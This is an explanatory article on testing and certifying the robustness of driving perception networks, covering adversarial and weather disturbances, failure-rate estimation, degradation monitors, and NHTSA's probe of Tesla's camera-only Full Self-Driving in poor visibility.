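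Existing attacks were more dangerous when they hid pedestrians. An older attack using a printed T-shirt, tested on three detectors, caused collisions in an average of 7 per cent of runs at 25 mph, 53 per cent at 30 mph and 80 per cent at 35 mph. The zero result for stop signs therefore doesn't mean component-level attacks are generally harmless. That result also comes from few runs, and the simulator dropped detections at random within each distance band, which may make long sequences of misses rarer than on a road.

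According to Khan and colleagues, most research still examines only individual components. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign results as a reason to test attacks on real hardware in a closed loop.

### Networks that output a path

An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. Because it doesn't output a list of objects, testers can't count missed pedestrians or write a contract for the accuracy of reported distances. They can compare the network's commands with a human driver's in recorded drives, or let the network drive in simulation.

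Offline tests on recordings often disagree with online tests, and *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that when they disagreed, the offline result was always more favourable. Small steering errors accumulate in a moving car. At 20 m/s, a constant heading error of one degree moves the car sideways by 0.35 metres a second. After 2.1 seconds, the car has drifted more than 0.735 metres, the limit that *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) applies within a driver's reaction time of 2.5 seconds. One-degree errors that alternate between left and right have the same average size but cause almost no drift.

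*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) found that steering networks with large errors on recordings always committed severe violations in simulation, but many violations in simulation had no warning sign in the recordings. Testing on recordings can therefore justify rejecting a steering network, but not accepting one.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) disturbed only the cameras of two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route in CARLA. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

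| Disturbance | Images affected | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | All | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| False objects (L-infinity size 4) | All | 23.4 | 70 |
| False objects (L-infinity size 4) | Every 4th | 1.1 | 70 |
| False objects (L-infinity size 4) | Every 11th | 60 | 42 |
| Severe coloured stripes | All | 0.3 | 60 |
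| Severe coloured stripes | Every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| Severe coloured stripes | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Disturbing fewer than two images a second was sometimes enough to cause collisions. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's greater resistance to its built-in safety controller. This is plausible, but the two systems also differ in other ways. With clean images, the controller made Interfuser so cautious that it ran out of time after 74.2 per cent of the route, without any violations. With every eleventh image blurred, it finished the route and scored 70, which is consistent with one red-light violation. The two runs scored nearly the same although only the first was safe, so a safety assessment should report collisions and violations separately from progress.

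End-to-end systems can also fail when their sensors are undisturbed. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two of them, UniAD and VAD, among aggressive simulated vehicles, and both did notably worse than in steady traffic. To attribute a crash to a sensor disturbance, testers therefore need to compare it with an undisturbed run in the same traffic.

The vehicle-level radius still applies to these systems, because it requires only a disturbance and a crash, but it is harder to measure. In the stopping example, every additional missed image makes things worse, so a tester can increase the number until the car crashes. On one route, however, Transfuser scored 100 with stripes on every fourth image and 21.6 with stripes on every eleventh. One route is too few to tell how much of this difference is chance, but surviving a large disturbance evidently does not guarantee surviving a smaller one.

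## What the smallest disturbance says about operational safety

The stopping-distance calculations assume a given run of missed images. An engineer also needs to know how often a network will produce such a run in use. The robustness radius does not give that frequency directly, because it measures how large a disturbance must be to cause an error, not how often such disturbances occur. The argument for using the radius is that some guarantees do not require frequencies.

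### A tolerance for sensor designers

Cheng and colleagues proposed using the network-wide bound as an assume-guarantee contract. The sensor team promises to keep the total measurement error below the bound, and the network team promises that confident decisions will not change as long as it stays there. The two teams can then work separately, and a new sensor whose error stays below the bound does not require a new analysis of the network.

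Their highway network, which has 60 inputs, illustrates what such a contract would require. For one of its actions, the bound on the total input error (the L1 norm) was 0.8089. If all 60 inputs can be wrong at once, each may be off by just under 0.8089 ÷ 60 = 0.0135. If the sensors' design ensures that no more than two are ever wrong together, each may be off by 0.40. The contract would apply only when the network rates that action at least 2.27 times as probable as any other. With the rank of 2 that Cheng and colleagues used, it would guarantee only that the action stays among the two most probable.

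The promise holds whatever causes the error, so it covers attackers without any estimate of how often they will strike.

Cheng and colleagues also suggest using the bound to compare networks, which works if the norm, α and the rank are the same for each. They propose adding the disturbed inputs that the solver finds to the training data. Both ideas are plausible, but the 2017 experiments tested only how fast the bounds could be computed.

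### Shifts, rotations and fog

Real sensor errors are seldom small when measured by a norm. Suppose a knock turns a camera with 1,600 pixels across 70 degrees by about 0.04 degrees, which moves the image sideways by one pixel. A zebra crossing with five white stripes has ten vertical edges, and if each is 50 pixels high, 500 pixels switch between black and white. With greyscale pixel values from 0 to 1, this disturbance has an L2 norm of √500, or about 22.4, and an L-infinity norm of 1, the largest possible.

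Requiring a larger radius does not solve the problem, because a network that tolerated every disturbance up to 22.4 would also have to give the same output when any 500 pixels changed, which is enough to erase a distant pedestrian. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not generally cover scaling or rotation.

Engineers can instead put the bound on the physical quantity that varies, such as an angle or the density of fog. In the Koschmieder model, fog moves each pixel in a straight line from its clear value towards the brightness of the fog. Suppose a linear classifier gives "pedestrian" a margin of 0.6 in clear air and −0.4 in an image of nothing but fog. If everything in view is 30 metres away and a share *t* of its light gets through, the margin is

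0.6*t* − 0.4(1 − *t*)

This reaches zero at *t* = 0.4. Setting e^(−30β) = 0.4 gives β = 0.031 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 98 metres. The classifier's decision therefore stays the same as long as visibility is above about 98 metres, and an engineer can compare that figure directly with the weather limits of the operational design domain. Measured by a norm on pixel values, the same fog would be a very large disturbance. If the fog has a brightness of 0.8, it changes a black pixel by 0.48, or 122 of 255 brightness steps.

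With a ReLU network, the margin is piecewise linear along this line, so a program can follow it from one kink to the next, which is far easier than searching every image within a given distance. In a real scene, objects lie at different distances and the line becomes a curve, so the program has to divide the curve into short pieces and bound each one. The certificates for turning or moving the car ahead, which cover a camera and a lidar together, divide the range of angles similarly.

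A physical bound holds only for the disturbance it models. Among the segmentation networks tested in both synthetic and real fog, performance in synthetic fog was a poor guide to performance in real fog, so a proof about the fog formula may be weak evidence of how a network will perform on a foggy road. A physical bound also lacks the norm bound's protection against arbitrary manipulation, so an engineer worried about both fog and attackers needs both kinds of bound.

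### Worst case and likely case

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per value has an L2 norm of about 7.8 (0.02 × √150,528). This is more than 15 times a certified radius of 0.5, yet such noise rarely changes the predicted class.

A linear classifier shows why. Let ‖w‖ be the L2 length of its weights, *m* its margin and *d* the number of inputs.

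1. The L2 radius is *r* = *m* ÷ ‖w‖, as for the classifier with three inputs.
2. Independent noise with standard deviation *s* raises some terms of the margin and lowers others. Most of this cancels, leaving a random change with standard deviation *s*‖w‖.
3. For that change to be comparable to *m*, *s* has to be about as large as *r*.
4. Noise with standard deviation *r* has a length of about *r*√*d*.

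Random noise therefore has to be roughly √*d* times as long as the worst disturbance to change a decision, or about 388 times as long for *d* = 150,528. With a radius of *r* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.02, the noise would have to land 25 standard deviations from its mean to change the decision, which in practice never happens. To change one decision in a thousand, *s* has to rise to 0.16, which makes the noise about 63 long, or 126 times the radius.

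*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves this relationship for linear classifiers. At one error in a thousand and 150,528 inputs, its formula gives a factor of at least 100. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to nonlinear classifiers if the border between classes is nearly flat. It also covers an attacker limited to a randomly chosen set of directions. With 100 such directions, the factor for the linear classifier falls from 388 to about 39. Experiments on standard datasets in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) agree with the theory. Random disturbances changed a label only after many attempts, and only when they were much larger than the smallest adversarial one.

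A network can therefore have a tiny radius and still perform excellently under sensor noise. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on both measures across 229 networks. The table shows one type of network on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the share of correct answers that stay correct when every value changes by a random amount up to the stated size.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Kept in noise up to 0.03 | Kept in noise up to 0.12 |
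|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| With random noise added | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Against attacks (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% |

The ordinary network failed on every image under attack but kept 97.6 per cent of its correct answers in mild noise. The two measures are still connected, because training against attacks improved both. It also made the network more resistant to random noise than training on random noise did. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that separate training methods for random disturbances may have little practical use.

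Accuracy under attack separates hardened networks from ordinary ones, but it is not a reliable guide to which hardened networks keep more of their answers under noise. Among the seven methods that use attacks during training, the one with the highest accuracy under attack, 49.1 per cent, kept 94.5 per cent of its answers in the stronger noise, while the one with the lowest, the hybrid in the table, kept 95.5 per cent.

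### Does a larger radius help in bad weather?

Weather does not cancel itself out the way independent noise mostly does. For the same linear classifier with a radius of 0.5, brightening every value by 0.02 produces a disturbance with the same L2 size as the noise, 7.8, but changes the margin by 0.02 times the sum of the weights. If the positive and negative weights balance, the margin does not change. In a classifier with the same radius but equal weights, where brightening works against the decision, the disturbance points in the worst possible direction and is 15 times as large as it needs to be to change the decision.

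*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) draws the same distinction for deep networks. Adversarial disturbances are typically fine-grained noise without meaning, while fog and blur form patterns across the whole image and shift the features the network computes from it.

Experiments on training against attacks give mixed results. The 2019 study of errors in noise found that such training made networks perform worse in fog and under altered contrast. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) starts from a similar earlier finding, that this training can reduce robustness when the test data differ from the training data. It then reports counterexamples for small attack sizes, so the effect evidently depends on how strongly a network is trained against attacks.

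Higher accuracy on clean images does not guarantee greater robustness either. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), the larger of two networks was more accurate on clean tissue images but not consistently more robust to six natural corruptions.

None of these studies checks whether the images with the smallest radii are the ones a network gets wrong in fog. A direct test would estimate the radius of each clear image, add fog until the decision changes, and correlate the radius with the amount of fog added. Until someone does this for driving detectors, a large radius is not evidence that a detector works in bad weather, and engineers have to test that separately.

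### Networks that are robustly wrong

A network that always gives the same answer has an infinite radius, since no disturbance can change its decision. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, give the example of a classifier that outputs "dogs" for every image. They therefore count an answer as robust only if it is also correct, a property known as astuteness.

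The simplest remedy is to report the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the radius exceeds a stated size. A network that always gives the same answer then scores no higher than the share of images for which that answer is correct. *PRBench* reports robustness only for the images that a network classifies correctly, which avoids crediting stable errors but hides differences in accuracy.

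Multiplying the columns of the table gives the share of all images that each network classifies correctly. In noise up to 0.03, the ordinary network is right on about 0.949 × 0.976 = 93 per cent of images, and the network trained against attacks on 84 per cent. In noise up to 0.12, the ordinary network falls to 45 per cent and the attack-trained network to 80 per cent. The attack-trained network is the better choice only if the camera is that noisy, which an engineer can measure.

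### Small changes that should change the decision

When a distant traffic light whose lamps are each 3×3 pixels turns from red to green, nine red pixels go dark and nine dark pixels turn green. If each of these pixels changes one colour value by 1, the L2 size of the change is √18, or about 4.2. The car has to respond to this change, even though it is smaller than the harmless noise of size 7.8.

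A network that classifies both images correctly must change its output somewhere between them, so at least one of the two has a radius of no more than 2.1. A certificate for a larger radius at both images would prove that the network misclassifies the light in one of them, so beyond a certain point a larger radius is a defect.

Measuring distance in L-infinity helps here, because the two lights differ by 1 and the noise by much less. Zhao and colleagues rely on a more general property of image datasets called r-separation, meaning that images with different true labels lie at least 2*r* apart in L-infinity, so a classifier can be right everywhere within *r* of each image. In the datasets studied, *r* was usually three to seven times the disturbance size that robustness tests use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang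 and colleagues, 2021) gives *r* as 0.106 for CIFAR-10, or 27 brightness steps.

That figure is half the smallest distance between differently labelled images in one dataset, and adding images can shrink it but never increase it. On a road, there may be no gap between differently labelled scenes. A pedestrian walking behind a van goes gradually from visible to hidden, and the correct label changes somewhere in between. Dong and colleagues recommend re-estimating the separation as new labelled data arrive.

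### How large is large enough?

Separation between classes limits how large the radius can be but does not set a minimum for passing, and no such minimum is generally accepted. An engineer can derive a minimum for a particular vehicle if the maximum sensor error is known, or if the operational design domain excludes fog that reduces visibility below a stated distance.

Even then, some images will miss the target. If 99 images in 100 meet it, the risk depends on how often the car encounters scenes like the one that doesn't, and how often a disturbance there causes an error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that requiring robustness to all disturbances is too conservative, and that the requirement should cover most of them instead. This is called probabilistic robustness, and the last two columns of the *PRBench* table report it for random noise.

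To get from there to a failure rate on the road, engineers divide the possible inputs into cells and weight each cell by the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use:

overall failure rate = sum over all cells of (share of use × failure rate in the cell)

Here is an example with three invented cells.

| Cell | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution | Share of all failures |
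|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.90 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 | 0.8% |
| Rain at night | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.000009 | 8.2% |
| Dense fog | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 91.0% |

The total is about 0.00011, or one failure in 9,100 images, and fog, the rarest cell, accounts for 91 per cent of it. Making the network perfect on clear days would lower the total by less than 1 per cent, while halving the failure rate in fog would lower it by 45 per cent. If the car moves to a town where fog makes up 2 per cent of driving instead of 1, its failure rate nearly doubles even though the network is unchanged.

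The weights also affect where to look for errors. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that testers waste effort on adversarial inputs that are unrealistic or rare in use, and proposes searching for ones a system is likely to meet. Frequency alone would be a poor guide in the example above, though, because most of the effort would go to clear days.

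### Estimating the failure rate of a real classifier

In their reliability study, Zhao and colleagues first applied this formula to a simple problem, classifying points on a square. They divided the square into 250 × 250 cells, each smaller than the separation between classes so that it had one true label. They estimated each cell's share of use by smoothing the recorded points into a density, and its failure rate by testing random points within it. They then added up the failure rates, weighted by share of use.

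The space of possible images has far too many cells to examine them all, so the study compressed each MNIST image into 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image into 16, divided these smaller spaces into cells, and examined only the cells with the highest use. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the 23,000 cells for CIFAR-10 take about 43 hours of computing.

| Data | Ordinary test error | Failure rate, all cells equal | Failure rate, weighted by use |
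|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

For both image datasets, the weighted failure rate is higher than the test error, because it also counts errors on disturbed versions of each image. The result depends heavily on the maximum size allowed for those disturbances. Dong and colleagues later used a size of 0.1 for CIFAR-10. In *PRBench*, random noise of that size changed 38 per cent of an ordinary network's correct answers, compared with 2 per cent at 0.03. The method sets this size from the distance between classes and does not relate it to the noise of an actual camera.

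The method rests on several other assumptions, which both papers set out openly:

- *The recorded data represent real use.* Developers usually collect balanced data so that a network learns every class, which overstates how common the rare ones are. A separate set of unlabelled recordings could correct this.
- *All disturbances within a cell are equally likely.* Changes in lighting, for instance, do not follow this pattern.
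- *Where a cell has no labelled data, the network's most frequent answer is the true one.* A region where the network is consistently wrong therefore counts as reliable.
- *The estimates for different cells are independent.* The papers concede that this is hard to justify and adopt it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable.

Examining only the most frequent cells can also miss most of the failures. In the three-cell example, the two most common cells cover 99 per cent of use but less than a tenth of the failures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a cautious assessor could assume that every unexamined cell always fails. With 1 per cent of use unexamined, that assumption adds 0.01 to the estimated failure rate, about 90 times the true total in the example. Dong and colleagues instead draw a random sample of cells and weight the results, which avoids the bias but may miss a rare and dangerous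 cell.

A certified radius that falls even slightly short of a cell's edge gives almost no evidence about the cell's failure rate. Both papers mention using the share of a cell that a proof covers, but that share can be tiny. If a proof covers 99 per cent of a cell's width in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it covers 0.99^3072 of the cell's volume, or about 4 parts in 10¹⁴. Estimating the failure rate then requires sampling.

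Dong and colleagues then tested detectors on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a small wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of sign. Training against attacks lowered the estimated failure rate on the underwater vehicle, but it cut the detector's average precision on the wheeled robot from 0.98 to 0.81. The results showed that such training can make a system less reliable overall. They developed the reliability argument only for classification and left localisation, detection timing and tracking for later.

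### Newer estimates

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a lower limit on probabilistic robustness. Their formula contains several quantities that are hard to compute, but most of them cancel when written out, leaving

share of disturbances resisted ≥ 1 − (average loss ÷ smallest loss at which the answer is wrong)

The loss used in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. If the answer is wrong or tied, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. An average loss of 0.01 under random noise therefore guarantees that the network classifies correctly under at least 98.6 per cent of disturbances. To guarantee a failure rate as low as the 0.00011 in the three-cell example, the average loss would have to be below 0.00008. The paper uses the limit mainly as a training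 objective and reports consistent gains from doing so. The limit is weak evidence for a safety case, because a network may be far more reliable than its average loss guarantees.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply the operational profile to driving without using a radius. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keep a separate estimate for each, with a measure of how little evidence supports it. They ran YOLOv12, a recent detector, on BDD100K driving images to test the method. The table shows how many of the labelled people the detector found.

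| Situation | People | Found | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 |

The estimate for fog is slightly higher than 5 ÷ 22 because the method starts from an assumed chance of one half and moves away from it as evidence accumulates. The starting point matters a great deal when there is almost no evidence. For example, the only truck in fog at night went undetected, but the estimate for that situation is still 0.33.

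Fog at dawn or dusk has by far the lowest detection rate in the table, but it accounts for only 17 of the 8,549 missed people, or 0.2 per cent. A rare situation can account for most of the failures, as in the three-cell example, only if the network almost never fails in common situations. This detector misses about a third of the labelled people in clear daylight, although the count doesn't show how many of those missed were close enough to the car to matter.

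As detectors improve in ordinary conditions, more of the remaining failures will come from situations with very few recordings. Estimating the detection rate in fog at dawn or dusk to within five percentage points would take about 290 labelled examples of people in those conditions. The 10,000 images in this test contained 22, so an engineer would need around 130,000 images with the same mix of weather.

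## Detecting degraded sensing while driving

Engineers have tested detectors thoroughly in clear weather but far less in dense fog, so a safety argument may have to cover only the conditions with good evidence. The car must then detect when it leaves those conditions. In the earlier fog example, a classifier's decision was safe as long as visibility stayed above about 98 metres. That result helps protect pedestrians only if the car can distinguish 120 metres of visibility from 60.

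Degradation detection identifies when sensing has become too poor to rely on while driving. An offline test compares the object detector's output with the true positions of objects, but a moving car doesn't have them, so its monitor has to use indirect signs.

### Signs of poor sensing

The simplest monitors check the sensor's hardware and data stream. They read temperatures, voltages, checksums and the time stamp on each image, and trigger when a value leaves its permitted range. A camera that takes 12 images a second should deliver one about every 83 milliseconds, so software can report a dead camera after three missing images, or a quarter of a second. These checks miss a bad view when the hardware is healthy. For example, a working camera in fog passes every check because it is recording the fog correctly.

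Image-quality monitors use the picture itself. Some count pixels at maximum brightness, a sign of glare, or measure how sharp the edges are. Others are neural networks that have learned from images labelled as clear or degraded. Software can also estimate visibility from the Koschmieder model, in which the difference in brightness between two surfaces shrinks by a factor of e^(−βd) over a distance *d*. Suppose a lane marking is 0.60 brighter than the asphalt at 10 metres and 0.30 brighter at 40 metres:

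0.30 ÷ 0.60 = e^(−30β), so β = 0.023 per metre and visibility = 3 ÷ 0.023 = 130 m

A monitor set to trigger below 150 metres would raise an alarm. The estimate makes the air seem foggier than it is if the paint further ahead is more worn, or at night, when headlights illuminate near paint more strongly than far paint. It also covers only the stretch of road it uses, so it can miss a fog bank 200 metres ahead.

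A degraded image doesn't always make the detector perform worse. A monitor based on the spread of pixel values would trigger in fog but miss motion blur, even though blur harmed detection more than fog did in tests by Xie and colleagues. Developers can instead train the monitor on the detector's errors, but they must then retrain the monitor whenever the detector changes.

A car with several kinds of sensor can also compare their readings. Suppose the camera places a vehicle at 48 metres, with a typical error of 3 metres, and the radar places it at 60 metres, with a typical error of 0.5 metres. If the errors are independent, the typical difference between the readings is √(3² + 0.5²) = 3.04 metres. The actual difference is 12 metres, almost four times as large, so a monitor that triggers at three times the typical difference would report a fault, but it wouldn't show which sensor was wrong.

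Comparing sensors fails when they degrade together, as cameras and lidar do in fog, or when an attacker makes their data agree. A camera-only car can compare overlapping views and successive images, but fog affects all of them, and low sun ahead can dazzle several forward cameras at once.

### Uncertainty and unfamiliar input

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately for the same task. Each receives the same image, and the monitor triggers when their outputs differ too much. If five networks give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.90, the standard deviation is 0.02. If they give 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.30, and the average of 0.5 is unreliable.

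Running five networks takes about five times the computing power of running one. Networks trained on the same recordings also tend to fail in the same situations. When glare hides a pedestrian completely, all five may classify the road as empty.

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a range around each new estimate. In a basic version for a network that estimates distance, an engineer collects 999 readings with known true distances, sorts the network's errors from smallest to largest and takes the 950th. If that error is 2.4 metres, each new range is the estimate plus or minus 2.4 metres. On average, at least 95 per cent of the new ranges will contain the true distance, provided that the new readings come from the same mix of conditions as the 999.

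A range of constant width cannot trigger an alarm, so the engineer can divide each error by a measure of how hard the image was, such as the spread of an ensemble, before sorting. Suppose the 950th of these ratios is 2.0. With an ensemble spread of 1.2 metres, the range is again plus or minus 2.4 metres. When fog increases the spread to 3 metres, the range grows to plus or minus 6 metres. The braking controller in the earlier perception contract could tolerate only 4.7 metres of overestimation, so the monitor triggers an alarm.

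The 95 per cent figure is an average over all conditions. If fog makes up 1 per cent of driving, the true distance could fall outside the range for every estimate made in fog and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee no longer applies if fog is more common on the road than in the calibration data. Some versions widen the range after recent errors, but they require the car to learn the true distance soon after each estimate.

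Out-of-distribution detectors flag images that differ too much from the training data. Many compare the network's internal features for each image with those for the training images, and raise an alarm when the distance exceeds a limit. Developers might set this limit so that 99 per cent of familiar images pass. At 12 familiar images a second, the other 1 per cent would still cause 432 false alarms an hour.

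A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can also raise false alarms and miss real dangers. It may flag a lorry with an unusual paint job that the detector finds easily, but miss a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark hedge because the scene looks like thousands of training images of hedges. The network's own confidence is no substitute for the monitor, because it can be high even for meaningless images.

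### False alarms and warning time

A monitor that reacts to every suspicious image gives too many false alarms, so developers usually make it wait for several suspicious images in a row before reacting. Suppose it checks 10 images a second, wrongly flags 1 per cent of clear images and correctly flags 90 per cent of degraded ones. If these errors were independent between images, waiting would have the following effect.

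| Flagged images needed in a row | False alarms in clear air | Average wait once sensing degrades | Distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 an hour | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| 2 | About 4 an hour | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| 3 | One in 28 hours | 0.4 s | 9 m |
| 5 | One in 280,000 hours | 0.7 s | 17 m |
| 20 | Practically none | 7.2 s | 181 m |

Real errors are not independent, so the five-image wait that seems ideal here may be too short in practice. A smear on the lens can cause a false flag in hundreds of consecutive images, which pushes developers towards longer waits. But a wait can also be too long. A single unflagged image resets the count, so the two-second rule in the last row takes more than seven seconds on average to trigger.

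Even in a delay of exactly two seconds, a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) covers 25 × 2 = 50 metres. Suppose a lorry has stopped 100 metres ahead, hidden from the detector by fog, and the car brakes fully when its monitor triggers. If the monitor triggers at once, the car needs 64.6 metres to stop, given the half-second delay and braking of 6 m/s² used earlier, and it stops 35 metres short of the lorry. If the monitor takes two seconds, the car hits the lorry at 13 m/s, or about 48 km/h.

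When the conditions a monitor detects are rare, most of its alarms are also false. Suppose the monitor waits for three images and the car meets dense fog once in 280 hours. Over those 280 hours, the monitor gives about ten false alarms and one genuine one. A driver who has checked the road ten times for nothing may not react quickly to the eleventh alarm. Raising the trigger level would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would also miss more genuine degradation.

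### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

Slowing down is the mildest response, and it works if the car can estimate how far away it can still detect an obstacle. If fog reduces that distance to 30 metres, a car with the same brakes and delay can stop in time only if it is travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h) or less. A car that only classifies visibility as "poor" can't choose a suitable speed. Slowing sharply in fast traffic also risks a collision from behind.

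Handing control to the driver adds the driver's reaction time to the monitor's delay. If the monitor takes two seconds and the driver another 2.5 to look up and brake, a car at 25 m/s travels 165 metres before it stops. An attentive driver may see the fog and brake before any alert, but an inattentive one may not react at all. In an earlier investigation of Autopilot, an older Tesla system, NHTSA identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. It noted that such crashes are often severe when the driver has stopped paying attention, because neither the system nor the driver reacts appropriately.

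Carmakers use cabin cameras to check that drivers are watching the road. Digital Trends (2026) reports that, according to Tesla's owner's manual, the company's camera-based monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Many people wear sunglasses in low sun, so the monitoring can be inactive in the same glare that affects the forward cameras.

A driverless car has to reach a safe stop by itself. Braking gently at 3 m/s² from 25 m/s takes about eight seconds and 104 metres. Throughout, the car must stay in its lane or find the hard shoulder, for which it can use radar, a stored map or data it recorded before the fog. Stopping in a live lane in fog endangers the vehicles behind, so a monitor that triggers early, while the car can still find a safe place to stop, is more useful than a precise one that triggers late.

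### The investigation of Tesla's camera-only system

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) handles poor visibility. Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system, and in customers' cars a driver must supervise it at all times. The agency has not announced a finding that the system is defective.

NHTSA opened the case *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The case covers an estimated 2.41 million vehicles, and the document describes the problem as a failure "to react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions".

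On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, an upgrade means the agency has enough information to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant. The upgrade could also provide the basis for seeking a recall, according to a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics.

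By then the count had risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the alleged problem had become more specific. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary of the first stage, describes a failure of FSD's degradation detection system to detect degraded sensing and warn the driver appropriately. The alleged defect therefore requires both that the sun can dazzle a camera and that the car failed to detect the condition or warned too late.

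In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone and introduced the degradation detection system. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

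The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla's analysis indicates that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. The agency's summaries do not give the analysis's findings for the other six.

When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's concern covers both the original system and the updated one. It raised the estimated number of vehicles to 3,203,754 and added six recent, possibly related incidents for analysis.

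Nine crashes among millions of cars do not give a failure rate, because the documents do not say how many miles FSD drove in glare, fog and dust. Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes crashes may have been under-reported as a result. None of the nine crashes came to NHTSA's attention through an owner's complaint, and its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no such complaints.

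### What the regulator asked in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, contains 24 numbered requests. In one, NHTSA asks Tesla at what distances its system can detect and classify objects and how accurately it measures relative speed. Tesla must answer for clear, well-lit conditions, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight, and give the severity, such as the visibility range, where known. If Tesla has no such measurements, it must supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to change.

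For each condition that makes the system hand control back to the driver, NHTSA also wants four intervals:

- from when an obscurity first comes into view to when the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection to any alert
- from the alert to disengagement

An engineer could use these intervals and the detection distances to repeat the hidden-lorry calculation for an actual Tesla. The agency also asks whether the car brakes or steers before the system disengages, and which poor-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all. The agency defines reduced visibility as only what the car cannot clear itself, so ordinary rain and darkness may not count if the wipers and headlights can handle them.

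NHTSA also asks about the balance between missed degradations and false alarms. For two versions of Tesla's monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it requests the trigger thresholds, the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data, and counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the number of missed degradations. Fewer false alarms would benefit drivers, but whether the changes were worthwhile depends on how many more degradations the monitor misses as a result.

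The letter also covers Tesla's 2024 decision to change its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove the chime. NHTSA asks for the reasons and for any tests of how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. A driver who is looking away won't see a silent alert, so this change could matter as much as the detection threshold.

Tesla had earlier given NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency now wants the emails, test records and safety assessments behind it. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not disclose the document's conclusions.

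### Tesla's position

Tesla (2025) described its approach to autonomy as "a camera-only architecture with neural networks". According to NHTSA, the company said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates camera degradation in glare. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for a technical description of the capability, test results, and a list of the cars and software versions that have it. The agency has also asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether the capability would have improved detection.

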